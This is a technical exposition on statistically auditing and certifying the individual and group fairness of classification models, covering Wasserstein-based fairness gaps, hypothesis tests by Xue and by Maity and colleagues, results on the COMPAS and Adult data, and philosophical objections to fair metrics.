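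Xue and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.0365, the midpoint of various estimates of the share of US prisoners who are innocent. They argued that moving defendants should not add more mistakes than courts already make. The comparison is loose, since a wrong forecast of reoffending is not a wrongful conviction, and they say there is no general recipe for choosing the tolerance.

The table shows averages over the 50 repetitions. The parity difference is the difference in how often two groups of defendants receive the favourable prediction, so zero means they receive it equally often.

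| Training method | Fairness gap | 95% interval | Accuracy | Parity difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.06 | 0.05 to 0.07 | 0.67 | −0.26 |
| Adversarial debiasing | 0.18 | 0.16 to 0.20 | 0.65 | −0.08 |
| Reweighting | 0.15 | 0.13 to 0.17 | 0.66 | −0.06 |
| Learned fair representation | 0.07 | 0.06 to 0.08 | 0.66 | −0.13 |
| Penalised logistic regression | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.02 | 0.66 | −0.22 |

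The ordinary model fails because even the lower end of its confidence interval is above 0.0365. Adversarial debiasing and reweighting greatly reduced the disparity between groups but raised the fairness gap from 0.06 to 0.18 and 0.15, respectively. Xue and colleagues found a large weight on race in the reweighted model, which helps balance the groups but changes the prediction for otherwise identical defendants.

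The worst-case plan also shows where the ordinary model goes wrong. Among defendants over 45 who did reoffend, the model correctly predicted reoffending for 31 Black men and 19 white men, but would have predicted no reoffending had they been women, in nearly all cases white women. For some young defendants who did not reoffend, it would have wrongly predicted reoffending had they been Black men. The plan left people aged 25 to 45 largely unchanged. An auditor can report patterns like these to the vendor without handing over the audit data.

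To select the penalised regression, Xue and colleagues fitted models with different penalties on the size of the weights, discarded those that failed the fairness test on a validation set, and kept the most accurate of the rest. In the run they describe in detail, the selected model does not use sex but does use race, so a model can meet this tolerance while treating some defendants differently by race.

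#### A simpler calculation for this metric

The metric in this study makes the statistical machinery unnecessary. It assigns zero distance to every permitted move, so the budget has no effect and each defendant's worst case doesn't depend on anyone else's. As with a budget of zero, the fairness gap is the share of defendants whom the model classifies correctly but would misclassify if their race or sex were different. This share is an average of zeros and ones, so its limiting distribution is Gaussian and the ordinary bootstrap works.

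The proportion of such defendants also has an exact confidence interval, because their number in a random sample follows a binomial distribution. If there are 40 among 2,000, the exact upper limit with 95 per cent confidence is about 0.026, and this limit is valid at every sample size. Hoeffding's inequality gives 0.047 for the same data, which is above the tolerance. The program and the $m$-out-of-$n$ bootstrap become useful when moves have a transport cost and different people's moves share one budget.

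### A gradient-based test for continuous inputs

With continuous features, the auditor can't list every type, and a gradient search may miss the worst input. Maity and colleagues therefore fix the search procedure in advance and test how much the loss rises at the inputs it reaches, whether or not these are the worst ones.

Their search, the gradient flow, starts at a person's own features $x_0$ and moves continuously in the direction that most increases the loss minus the penalty:

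$$\frac{dX}{dt}=\nabla_x\big\{\ell(h(X),y_0)-\lambda\,d_x(X,x_0)^2\big\},\qquad X(0)=x_0.$$

The flow stops at a fixed time $T$, and the unfair map $\Phi$ sends the person to the point $X(T)$. The loss minus the penalty never decreases along the flow, and the penalty starts at zero, so the loss at the end is at least as high as at the start.

The auditor computes the ratio of the loss after the move to the loss before it for each of $N$ people. Let $S_N$ be the average ratio and $V_N$ its standard deviation. The test statistic is

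$$T_N=S_N-\frac{1.645}{\sqrt N}\,V_N,$$

and the auditor rejects the model as unfair if $T_N$ exceeds the tolerance $\delta$. The number 1.645 comes from the Gaussian distribution and gives a 5 per cent error rate. No special bootstrap is necessary. Once the model, the multiplier and the search are fixed, each person's ratio depends only on her own record, so $S_N$ is an ordinary average and the central limit theorem applies.

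The argument works for any fixed procedure, including the small steps a computer must take to follow the flow. Maity and colleagues bound the error from these steps, but their bound contains the factor $e^{LT}$, where $L$ limits how fast the search direction can change and $T$ is how long the search runs. In their main experiment, the multiplier of 50 makes $L$ about 100, and $T$ is 5, so the factor is around $10^{217}$. It is better for the auditor to define the unfair map as the output of the steps, because then there is no approximation error to bound.

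Maity and colleagues recommend their test mainly for a company's own investigators because, unlike Xue and colleagues' statistic, it needs the model's gradients. The test also fixes the multiplier instead of the transport budget, so its result does not refer to any particular Wasserstein ball.

#### Violations that the search misses

The test controls the false alarm rate for any stopping time, but it may pass an unfair model if a search stops too early. For applicant A in the earlier example, the flow stops at the small peak, where her loss has tripled, so the auditor records a ratio of 3 instead of at least 8.

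Maity and colleagues acknowledge this drawback and recommend running the search for as long as the computing budget allows. In their experiment on the Adult data, the test rejected the unfair models only after enough search steps, and it never rejected the model trained with SenSR, the method of Yurochkin and colleagues. A vendor who chooses the stopping time could therefore pass the test by stopping early, so the auditor has to set it.

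### The threshold of 1.25

Maity and colleagues set $\delta=1.25$ by analogy with the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. Under this rule of thumb, an employer's selection rate for any race, sex or ethnic group should be at least four-fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The inverse of four-fifths is 1.25, so they allow the loss to rise to at most 1.25 times its original value.

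The analogy is weak in several ways. The rule compares groups, while the test compares a person with a comparable counterpart. Maity and colleagues present 1.25 as the limit for an individual, but the test applies it to an average. If 99 people have a ratio of 1 and one has a ratio of 26, the average is 1.25.

Ratios also depend heavily on how small the original loss was. With the logarithmic loss, if the model gives a person's true outcome a probability of 0.999, the loss is 0.001. If a comparable input lowers the probability to 0.9, the loss becomes about 105 times as large. A similar drop from 0.5 to 0.4 multiplies the loss by only 1.3. Maity and colleagues acknowledge that small losses inflate the variance and make violations harder to detect.

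They also offer a version based on error rates, which divides the share of wrong predictions after the move by the share before it. This removes the problem with tiny individual losses but allows accurate models a smaller absolute increase in errors. A model whose error rate rises from 20 to 25 per cent just passes, while one whose error rate rises from 2 to 3 per cent fails.

The tolerance of 1.25 comes from the four-fifths rule in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, whose legal basis is now in doubt. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination. According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would rescind the EEOC's interpretive parts of the guidelines from January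 2027, without changing how other agencies apply them. The statistics are the same for any tolerance, but an auditor who uses 1.25 needs a better reason than the four-fifths rule.

### Results on income and reoffending

On the Adult data, Maity and colleagues trained four kinds of model on 80 per cent of the records and tested them on the rest, repeating this ten times. They left race and sex out of the inputs, and built the fair metric from classifiers that predict race and sex from the other features. The search took 500 steps. The table gives the average test statistic for both versions of the test, and the number of times each version rejected the model.

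| Training method | Balanced accuracy | Loss ratio, lower limit | Rejected | Error-rate ratio, lower limit | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 81.7% | 3.68 | 10 of 10 | 2.26 | 10 of 10 |
| Sensitive directions removed | 82.5% | 1.66 | 9 of 10 | 1.80 | 8 of 10 |
| Reductions (group fairness) | 80.0% | 5.71 | 10 of 10 | 3.28 | 10 of 10 |
| SenSR | 76.5% | 1.02 | 0 of 10 | 1.08 | 0 of 10 |

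Reductions, a method that trains for equal error rates across groups, nearly eliminated the difference between men and women but had the highest loss ratio. SenSR was the only method to pass every time, but it lowered balanced accuracy by about five points. On the COMPAS data, the loss ratios were 2.39 for the ordinary network, 1.76 for Reductions and 1.10 for SenSR. Reductions did slightly better than the ordinary network there but still failed every time.

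Removing the sensitive directions probably failed because the developer and the auditor estimated them from different data. The developer used the training records, and the auditor used the test records. If the two estimates had matched, the model's output could not have changed along the sensitive directions, because the model would never have received them. Any difference between the estimates allows some changes to the input that count as zero distance under the auditor's metric but still affect the output.

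Learning the metric from the test records also weakens the test's guarantee, because each person's ratio then depends on everyone else's record. Maity and colleagues' theory requires a separate dataset for learning the metric, and under their bound the effect of metric error is negligible only if the error shrinks faster than $1/N$. If the error shrinks as one over the square root of the number of records, as is typical, the separate dataset needs many more than $N^2$ records. Each test set has roughly 9,000 people, so that is well over 80 million records. The bound is a worst case, and the number needed in practice is probably much smaller.

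A simulation with two features, one of them sensitive, shows how lenient the test is and how much it depends on an accurate metric. A fair logistic regression puts no weight on the sensitive feature, but with a threshold of 1.25 the test accepted weights on it of up to about 1.5. When Maity and colleagues rotated the sensitive direction in the metric by 5 or 10 degrees, the test began to reject models with a large weight on the legitimate feature, even though these were fair under the true metric.

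### Passing a test and being certified

Both tests take the model's fairness as the null hypothesis and reject it only on strong evidence. A model can therefore pass because it is fair or because the auditor has too few records to show that it is not. Maity and colleagues write that passing a test with a small Type I error rate is the usual standard of proof in science. But a Type I error here means rejecting a fair model, so keeping that error rate small protects the vendor from false accusations without assuring applicants that a model that passes is fair.

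The auditor takes as the null hypothesis that the model's gap exceeds the tolerance, and certifies the model only if the 95 per cent upper confidence limit for the gap is below the tolerance. The chance of certifying a model whose gap is too large is then at most 5 per cent.

The table shows how the two standards differ for a tolerance of 0.0365. The gap here is a share of people, as in the COMPAS study. The lower and upper limits each have 95 per cent confidence and come from the Gaussian approximation.

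| People audited | Sample gap of 0.06 | Sample gap of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.021 to 0.099: passes, not certified | 0.002 to 0.058: passes, not certified |
| 400 | 0.040 to 0.080: rejected | 0.016 to 0.044: passes, not certified |
| 3,000 | 0.053 to 0.067: rejected | 0.025 to 0.035: certified |

With 100 people, both models pass the test, although one has a gap well above the tolerance. A vendor has an incentive to supply as few records as possible to pass the test, but as many as possible to get a certificate.

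In the COMPAS study, only the penalised regression has an average upper limit below the tolerance of 0.0365. It passes the test and also meets the stricter standard for a certificate, whereas the other four methods fail both. But these limits are averages over 50 models, and a certificate applies to a single model. The upper limit for the penalised regression averaged 0.02 with a spread of 0.02, so it probably exceeded the tolerance in some repetitions. The procedure that selected this model also used the weaker standard of the test. It kept every candidate whose *lower* limit was below the tolerance, which would include almost any candidate on a small validation set.

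The results for SenSR are harder to interpret because Maity and colleagues' tables give only the lower limit, but the variation between repetitions allows a rough estimate of the upper limit. On the Adult data, the lower limit of 1.021 varied by 0.008. If this is close to the standard error, the upper limit is about $1.021+2\times1.645\times0.008$, or 1.05, which is below 1.25. On the COMPAS data, the lower limit of 1.098 varied by 0.061, which puts the upper limit at about 1.30. Because this is above 1.25, the COMPAS model did not qualify for a certificate by this estimate, although it passed every test.

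Even an upper limit of 1.05 covers only the inputs that the gradient search reached. For a certificate of the worst case with continuous inputs, the auditor has to combine the statistical limit with a sound bound on each inner maximisation. With a multiplier fixed in advance, let $u_i$ be an upper bound on $\phi_\lambda(x_i,y_i)$ minus the person's actual loss, computed by the same fixed procedure for everyone, and let $\bar u$ and $s_u$ be the average and standard deviation of these values. Then

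$$\lambda\varepsilon+\bar u+\frac{1.645}{\sqrt N}\,s_u$$

is an upper limit on the population's fairness gap with approximately 95 per cent confidence. In the example of ten people, with $\lambda=4$ and a budget of 0.02, Ana contributes 0.6, Ben 0.2 and the others nothing. The average is 0.08 and the standard deviation 0.18. If a sample of 10,000 had the same values, the limit would be 0.163, compared with 0.172 from Hoeffding's inequality. The sampling margin falls from 0.012 to 0.003, but the limit now relies on a large-sample approximation, which can be poor if a few rare people account for most of the gap.

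### Newer audits and the burden of proof

Most recent work on statistical audits concerns group fairness, but the way it treats evidence also applies to individual fairness. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2023) distinguish certifying a group from flagging it. To certify a group, the auditor must reject the hypothesis that the model fails to meet the tolerance for that group. They consider a false certificate more serious than a false flag, so they limit the chance of issuing even one false certificate across all groups but allow a stated proportion of flags to be wrong.

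This standard requires more data. In one of their simulations, an audit of 100 records certified only 14.5 per cent of the subgroups that truly met the tolerance, while an audit of 1,600 records certified 70.9 per cent.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (Tang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) also concerns group fairness. It describes its method as distribution-free certification, meaning that the method assumes no particular shape for the data, though the error rate is exact only in the limit of large samples. To test a proposed value of the disparity, the method finds the weights on the records that are closest to equal while producing that value, without assuming a bell curve or resampling. The further the weights have to move from equal, the less plausible the value is. In simulations with 2,000 to 8,000 records, the method's 95 per cent confidence regions contained the true disparities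 94 to 95 per cent of the time, against 89 to 93 per cent for the bootstrap.

Tang and colleagues' algorithm tests whether all disparities are exactly zero and returns "Model fairness certified" whenever it fails to reject this. This puts the burden of proof the wrong way round. Hardly any real model has disparities of exactly zero, so almost every model would fail with enough data and pass with little enough. Their confidence regions avoid this problem, since an auditor can check whether the whole region lies within a tolerance. Empirical likelihood could also be used for individual fairness, because it gives confidence intervals for averages, and the bound on the gap depends on an ordinary average when the multiplier is fixed.

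Some Wasserstein tests measure how far the data would have to move before the model counted as fair, rather than the worst-case risk. *Testing Fairness with Utility Trade-offs* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2025) does this for strong demographic parity, a group criterion, combined with a minimum level of utility. *Wasserstein projection distance for fairness testing of regression models* (2025) gives a related test for models that predict a number. Both tests start from the hypothesis that the model is fair.

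An auditor can also report that the evidence is insufficient. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit that queries a model about one person at a time and stops when the evidence for compliance or violation is strong enough. If the query budget or the pool of people runs out first, the result is inconclusive. This paper too is about group fairness. It tests two models trained on the Adult data, whose true-positive rates for men and women differed by 0.075 in the first model and 0.082 in the second, against a tolerance of 0.05. Over 20 runs each, the audit rejected the first model 20 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, and the remaining runs were inconclusive. An auditor who counted every failure to reject as a pass would have passed the models in all of those remaining runs. A comparison of the rates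 over all 3,362 high earners in the pool rejected both models every time.

The stopping rule used by Pitsiorlas and colleagues favours the vendor. The audit rejects a model once the data are 16 times as likely under violation as under compliance, but accepts it once they are 4.75 times as likely under compliance. These thresholds come from nominal error rates of 5 per cent for rejecting a compliant model and 20 per cent for accepting a violating one, and Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim that the procedure achieves these rates exactly. An auditor issuing a certificate would want the stricter rate to apply to accepting a violating model.

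## What a certificate promises to the people judged

Suppose an auditor certifies that a bank's model has a fairness gap of at most 0.01, using a loss of 0 or 1 and a budget of 0.001, and the bank uses the model on 10,000 applicants. Up to 100 of them may get a correct decision while a comparable applicant with the same true outcome would get a wrong one. An applicant can't tell from the certificate whether she is one of them.

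The average still limits how many people can have a wrongly judged counterpart close by. Suppose more than a share $g$ of people had one at a squared distance below $\varepsilon/g$. The auditor could then move more than a share $g$ of the population within the budget, and the gap would exceed $g$. With a gap of 0.01 and a budget of 0.001, at most 100 of 10,000 applicants can therefore have such a counterpart closer than about 0.32. All 10,000 could have one at that distance or farther, because the budget lets the auditor move at most 100 of them that far.

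The certificate also does not limit how the 100 applicants with wrongly judged counterparts are spread across groups. If 200 of the applicants are women over 60, all 100 could be in that group, making up half of it. The auditor could certify the group separately, but with 200 records Hoeffding's margin alone is 0.087.

### What a test based on losses can miss

A lender that rejects everyone has a fairness gap of zero at every budget, because changing an applicant's features never changes the decision. Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues against individual fairness in general with the example of a system that rejects every college applicant. The system treats similar people alike, yet applicants who would have succeeded can rightly call it unfair. One reply is that the system is unjust or harmful, but not unfair. Fleisher answers that a rejected applicant who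 called it unfair would not be mistaken, and that a notion of fairness that permits such a system is of little use to anyone trying to make software more ethical.

Bounding the worst-case risk instead of the gap helps if the lender's policy makes many errors. If 70 per cent of applicants would have repaid, a policy of rejecting everyone has a worst-case risk of 0.70. But in the Adult data only about 25 per cent of people earn at least $50,000, so a model that predicts a low income for everyone has a worst-case risk of about 0.25 and passes at a tolerance of 0.30.

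Fleisher also describes a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, whose makers raise everyone's score by the same amount for no reason. Suppose the loss is the absolute difference between score and outcome, half the defendants reoffended, and every score rises by 0.2 without any going above 1. The loss then rises by 0.2 for each person who did not reoffend and falls by 0.2 for each who did. Because the auditor cannot change outcomes, these changes cancel in every population in the ball, and the average loss, the gap and the worst-case risk stay the same. The change would have shown up under squared error, whose average rises by 0.04 if the mean score was right beforehand.

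The search also looks only for increases in loss. Suppose 1,000 applicants would all repay, the distance between applicants who differ only in sex is zero, and the model approves every man and rejects every woman. If 900 of the applicants are men, the auditor can turn 900 correct decisions into wrong ones by changing the men's sex, and the gap is 0.9. If only 100 are men, the gap is 0.1, because the 900 women already have the highest possible loss. The same model therefore gets a better result when it wrongly rejects more people. An auditor can correct for this by also computing how far the average loss could fall if people moved to comparable inputs, which is 0.1 in the first population and 0.9 in the second.

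The worst-case risk is 1 in both populations, but it has a different weakness. A model can fail the test on worst-case risk through inaccuracy alone, without treating any two comparable applicants differently. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues argue in *What's Individual About Individual Fairness?* that a fairness notion should rest on comparisons, and that any failure of individual fairness should leave finite evidence. When the gap exceeds the tolerance, there are always pairs of comparable applicants whom the model treats differently.

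#### Biased records

The certificate assumes that the recorded outcomes are correct. It can still detect a model that copies a biased record by scoring comparable men and women differently, because replacing the features of a man with a good record with those of a comparable woman then raises the loss. It cannot detect a bias that affects comparable people equally. Suppose 100 comparable employees all did good work, but a supervisor recorded 60 of them as failures. According to the records, a hiring model that rejects everyone like them is wrong 40 times, and one that accepts them all is wrong 60 times. Both models have a gap of zero, and the one that rejects everyone has the lower worst-case risk. The population with corrected records is at infinite distance, so it lies outside the ball for any budget.

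*A Distributionally Robust Approach to Fair Classification* (Taskesen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) deals with group fairness and assigns a finite distance to changing an outcome or a sensitive attribute. A large distance expresses strong trust in the recorded data. This approach fits poorly into an individual certificate. If changing an outcome counts as a distance of $\kappa$, a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ allows a share $\varepsilon/\kappa$ of outcomes to change, and in the worst case each change makes a correct prediction wrong. With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $\kappa=0.1$, practically every model then has a gap of at least 0.01, even one that treats everybody alike. This makes some allowance for careless records but doesn't show the direction of any bias in them.

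### Comparing outputs instead of losses

Yurochkin and Sun (2020), in *SENSEI*, remove the outcomes from the definition. Their measure is the largest average change in the model's output when people move to comparable inputs:

$$D(b)=\sup_{\Pi}\ \mathbb E_{(x,x')\sim\Pi}\big[d_y(h(x),h(x'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_{\Pi}\big[d_x(x,x')\big]\le b.$$

The plan $\Pi$ pairs each person $x$ in the population with a counterpart $x'$, and $b$ caps the average distance between them, not the squared distance. SenSeI (Sensitive Set Invariance), their training method, adds this measure to the ordinary loss as a penalty. (They call a bound on $D(b)$ distributional individual fairness, a name that Wicker and colleagues later gave to their own, different condition.)

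An auditor can compute the measure after training by using the same kind of dual and replacing the loss with the change in output. Yurochkin and Sun prove that the sample value approaches the population value for a whole class of models. Their error bound is as loose as the original theorem's, and its budget term is again 7.1 for a sample the size of the Adult data and an average distance of 0.032. But the bound needs no Lipschitz condition, so it also covers models that treat people at distance zero differently. Hoeffding's inequality works as before for one finished model and fresh records.

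The measure solves two of the problems above. Biased records cannot distort it, because it doesn't use them. It also counts a change of output in either direction, so the rule that approves men and rejects women scores 1 whether there are 900 men or 100. A constant model still gets the best possible score, zero, as Yurochkin and Sun point out. They think separating fairness from accuracy is an advantage because the developer can then choose the trade-off, but an auditor must also check accuracy.

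Yurochkin and Sun write that their condition implies the risk-based one. This holds for the fairness gap if the loss changes no faster than the output. With the absolute loss, for example, the gap at budget $\varepsilon$ is at most $D(\sqrt\varepsilon)$. It can fail for other losses, such as the logarithmic loss, which rises from 4.6 to 6.9 when the model's probability for the true outcome drops from 0.01 to 0.001, even though the output barely changes. The condition also doesn't limit the worst-case risk, since a constant model meets it and can still be wrong about almost everyone.

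The measure is still an average, but it limits how many people can face a large difference. Moving each person to her worst counterpart within distance $b$ stays within the cap, so the average of these worst differences is at most $D(b)$. The share of people whose worst difference is $\tau$ or more is therefore at most $D(b)/\tau$, because a larger share would push the average above $D(b)$. If $D(b)$ is 0.02, at most 1,000 of 10,000 applicants have a counterpart within $b$ whose approval probability differs by 0.2 or more.

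Yurochkin and Sun tested SenSeI on detecting abusive online comments and on predicting people's occupations from short biographies. They measured how often the prediction stayed the same when they swapped identity words such as "gay" and "straight" in the comments, or male and female pronouns in the biographies. SenSR is their earlier method. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten splits of the data.

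| Task and measure | Ordinary network | SenSR | SenSeI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, balanced accuracy | 80.7 | 79.4 | 79.1 |
| Comments, same answer for all 50 identity words | 62.1 | 72.9 | 77.3 |
| Biographies, balanced accuracy | 84.2 | 84.2 | 84.3 |
| Biographies, same answer for both pronouns | 94.2 | 97.6 | 97.7 |

Training with SenSeI did not reduce accuracy on the biographies, and reduced it by about a point and a half on the comments. The model's prediction still changed with the identity word for nearly a quarter of comments. On the Adult data, SenSeI scored higher than SenSR on the husband-and-wife check (94.5 against 93.4 per cent) but lower on the check across sexes and races (96.3 against 98.4 per cent). Its balanced accuracy was also 2.1 points lower than SenSR's.

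### Objections to the fair metric

All these measures depend on the fair metric, and philosophers doubt that a metric can settle what is fair. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) connects individual fairness with Aristotle's maxim that like cases should be treated alike. Legal theorists have long called the maxim empty because it doesn't specify which similarities matter.

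Fleisher makes the same point with two universities. One trains its admissions model on records that favour white applicants, who do succeed more often there because of racism on campus and in the job market. The other adds points to Black applicants' test scores because they have less access to test preparation. Each university can write down a metric under which its model treats similar people similarly. Only a prior moral judgment separates the two cases, so individual fairness cannot be the definition of fairness. A defender can reply that the metric is a useful summary of people's existing moral judgments. Fleisher finds this promising wherever a coherent metric exists, and a metric of this kind is enough for a certificate. The certificate proves that the model follows a stated standard to within a stated amount, so someone who rejects the standard has no reason to be reassured.

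Fleisher also objects that the method of Yurochkin and colleagues requires the same result when only a sensitive attribute changes, which seems to rule out affirmative action. This requirement comes from the usual choice of sensitive directions, not from the method itself. In Fleisher's own example, a white applicant with a test score of 1400 counts as similar to a Black applicant with 1250. If scores are measured in units of 150 points and race is coded as 0 for white and 1 for Black, the applicants differ by the vector (−1, 1). If the auditor makes this the only sensitive direction, these two applicants are at distance zero, while a white and a Black applicant with equal scores are 0.71 apart. A model that adds 150 points to Black applicants' scores then passes and one that ignores race fails, though someone still has to justify the figure of 150.

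Binns argues that if a metric can correct for disadvantage in this way, individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle, and an apparent conflict comes from different assumptions about why groups differ. In the COMPAS study, two methods that narrowed the disparity between groups widened the fairness gap. On Binns's account, the parity measure suits someone who attributes the groups' different records to injustice, while the metric suits someone who takes those records at face value. This explains the conflict well, but the auditor still needs to know how much of the difference is due to injustice to build the corrected metric.

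A metric built from people's judgments of similarity can also carry biases that the judges share, because pooling many judgments cancels only random mistakes. If most of the judges read a career break as a lack of commitment, adding more judges will not remove that bias from the metric. The method of Olson and colleagues allows only for random mistakes, and the error bound for a wrong metric helps only an auditor who knows how wrong the metric might be. Fleisher recommends checking group statistics as well, since a bias in the metric may show up there.

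According to Fleisher, no accurate metric exists for some decisions. Bridget and Claire have the same grades and the same test score of 1300. Bridget has volunteered for charity, Claire has won science competitions, and the admissions committee cannot choose between them. Claire then retakes the test and scores 1320, which is an improvement, but the committee still cannot choose. If the committee's indecision means that the two are equally far from an ideal applicant, Bridget's distance must equal Claire's both before and after the retake. That is impossible, because the retake brought Claire closer to the ideal.

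The argument treats indecision as exact equality. Suppose the committee cannot act on differences below 0.05. Then distances of 1.00 for Bridget, 1.02 for Claire before the retake and 0.99 after it are consistent with everything the committee did. These figures are more precise than anything its members believe, so an auditor in this position should repeat the audit with several plausible metrics and report the largest gap. Fleisher suggests replacing the metric with a partial ranking, but a ranking lacks the magnitudes needed to define a transport budget.

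Even a perfect metric compares people only by their recorded features. Binns contrasts this with individual justice, the idea that each case should be judged on its own facts. Everyone with the same features gets the same output, so an individually fair model still generalises about groups, though much smaller ones. If an applicant missed payments because she was in hospital and the model has no field for the reason, a certificate doesn't help her, and she needs a person to review her case.

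### Choosing the budget

The budget is meaningful only relative to the metric's scale. If a vendor multiplies every distance by ten, the same budget moves people only a tenth as far, so the gap may shrink but cannot grow. *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* (2023) proves that individual fairness is open to manipulation when a model predicts scores, and argues that it is a very weak requirement under some metrics. An auditor should therefore fix the metric and its scale before looking at the model.

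Yurochkin and colleagues call $\varepsilon$ a "moving budget" and list values of 0.1 for the word-rating task and 0.001 for the Adult data among their training settings. One way to justify a value is to choose the largest distance $r$ at which two people still count as comparable, then set the budget to $r^2$, which allows everyone to move that far. On the Adult data, where the numerical features are in standard deviations, a budget of 0.001 corresponds to an $r$ of about 0.03.

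The budget caps only the average move, so it still allows a few moves between people who are not comparable at all. Yurochkin and Sun note that an average cap is stricter on the model than a per-person cap in this respect. An auditor with a firm view of $r$ should use the per-person cap or report both results.

Other authors choose the radius for other purposes. Wicker and colleagues base theirs on observed differences between US states, and Taskesen and colleagues make the ball large enough to contain the true distribution with high confidence. Neither choice defines which people are comparable. If incomes fall from one year to the next, more applicants end up near the cutoff, and even a perfectly fair model may make more mistakes. When the radius is large enough to cover that drift, the gap reflects both the harder population and any unequal treatment, and we can't tell them apart from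 the gap alone.

If no single budget can be justified, the auditor can report the smallest budget at which the gap exceeds the tolerance. In the example of ten people, the gap is 0.10 at a budget of 0.01 and rises by 0.005 for each extra 0.001 of budget. With a tolerance of 0.12, the model passes up to a budget of 0.014. Readers can decide whether people separated by a move of that size are still comparable.

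A certificate gives no protection in a population outside its ball, such as borrowers after a recession, when fewer of them repay. Rejected applicants may also be outside it, because a bank learns who repays only from the people it lends to.

### Certificates for groups

Some certificates instead bound disparities between groups, such as the difference in approval rates between men and women who would repay. *From Fragile to Certified* (Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi, 2025) bounds the largest disparity in any population within a Wasserstein ball. Changing anyone's sex or outcome has infinite transport cost, so the auditor can only change people's other features. She widens the disparity by moving people across the boundary between approval and rejection, starting with those whose moves widen it most per unit of transport cost, much as she moved Ana before Ben.

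Small groups are harder to certify. If 400 men and 100 women in the sample repaid, moving one woman across the boundary changes the women's approval rate by one percentage point, while moving one man changes the men's by a quarter of a point. In a test on home-equity credit data, Ehyaei and colleagues trained 10,000 classifiers on 1,000 records each. The worst-case disparity at a radius of 0.01 was usually above the disparity in the full dataset, as a certificate requires. But their algorithm searches for each person's nearest boundary point with a version of Newton's method, which can return one that is not the nearest. The algorithm then overestimates the distance and may report too small a disparity.

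To cover the population's worst case at radius $\delta$, they recommend auditing the sample at $\delta+\alpha/\sqrt N$, where $\alpha$ is a constant that they do not evaluate. (The inequality they print beside this advice goes the other way. It limits how far the sample's worst case can exceed the population's.)

A small fairness gap does not imply a small group disparity. Suppose everyone would repay, all men have a repayment score of 8, all women have a score of 4, and the model approves scores of 6 and above. Moving a man below the cutoff has a transport cost of at least 4, so the gap at a budget of 0.001 is at most 0.00025. Yet the model approves every man and no woman. Nor does a small group disparity imply a small fairness gap. Suppose a model approves husbands born on even days of the month and wives born on odd days. It approves men and women equally often, and small shifts in their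 features hardly change that. But if husbands and wives are at distance zero, changing a husband to a wife flips every decision.

Kang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Some Distributional Fairness with Subpopulation Decomposition*, bound a model's average loss in a hypothetical fair population. A population is fair here if every group has the same base rate, such as the share of people who repay. It must also lie within a chosen Hellinger distance of the original population. This distance compares how often each kind of person occurs, and runs from 0 for identical populations to 1 for populations with no kind of person in common. If the model's error is at most some amount for each outcome in every group, then approval rates and error rates in the fair population differ between groups by at most that amount. A bound on the overall average loss does not guarantee this.

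The auditor needs only summary statistics of the loss in each group, not access to the model's internals. If only the sizes of the groups and their base rates change, the bound is exact apart from sampling error. In tests on six datasets, the bound was close to the highest losses among 30,000 generated fair populations. It was looser when people's other features could also change.

If the chosen distance is too small, no fair population lies within it and there is no certificate. For a given distance, this depends only on the data, though Kang and colleagues take it as a sign that a model trained on such data is probably unfair. In the Adult data, men make up 67 per cent of the records, and 31 per cent of men and 11 per cent of women earn at least $50,000. The nearest population with equal base rates is at a Hellinger distance of about 0.084. At any smaller distance, even a fair model cannot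 receive a certificate.

This certificate does not follow from the individual one, because it covers changes in the share of each outcome. A model that predicts a low income for everyone has a fairness gap of zero and misclassifies a quarter of the people in the Adult data. If 35 per cent of both sexes had high incomes, a population at a Hellinger distance of about 0.12 from that data, the model would misclassify 35 per cent.

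A certificate over a Hellinger ball does not imply the individual certificate, because a population within a Hellinger distance of 0.1 can contain at most 2 per cent people who do not occur in the data. Suppose a model is right about every real applicant but would reject any man with the work history of a typical woman, and no such man has ever applied. Its average loss is at most 0.02 in every population within that distance. But if work history is a sensitive direction, the auditor can give every man who would repay the work history of a typical woman without using any of the transport budget, and the model will reject them all.
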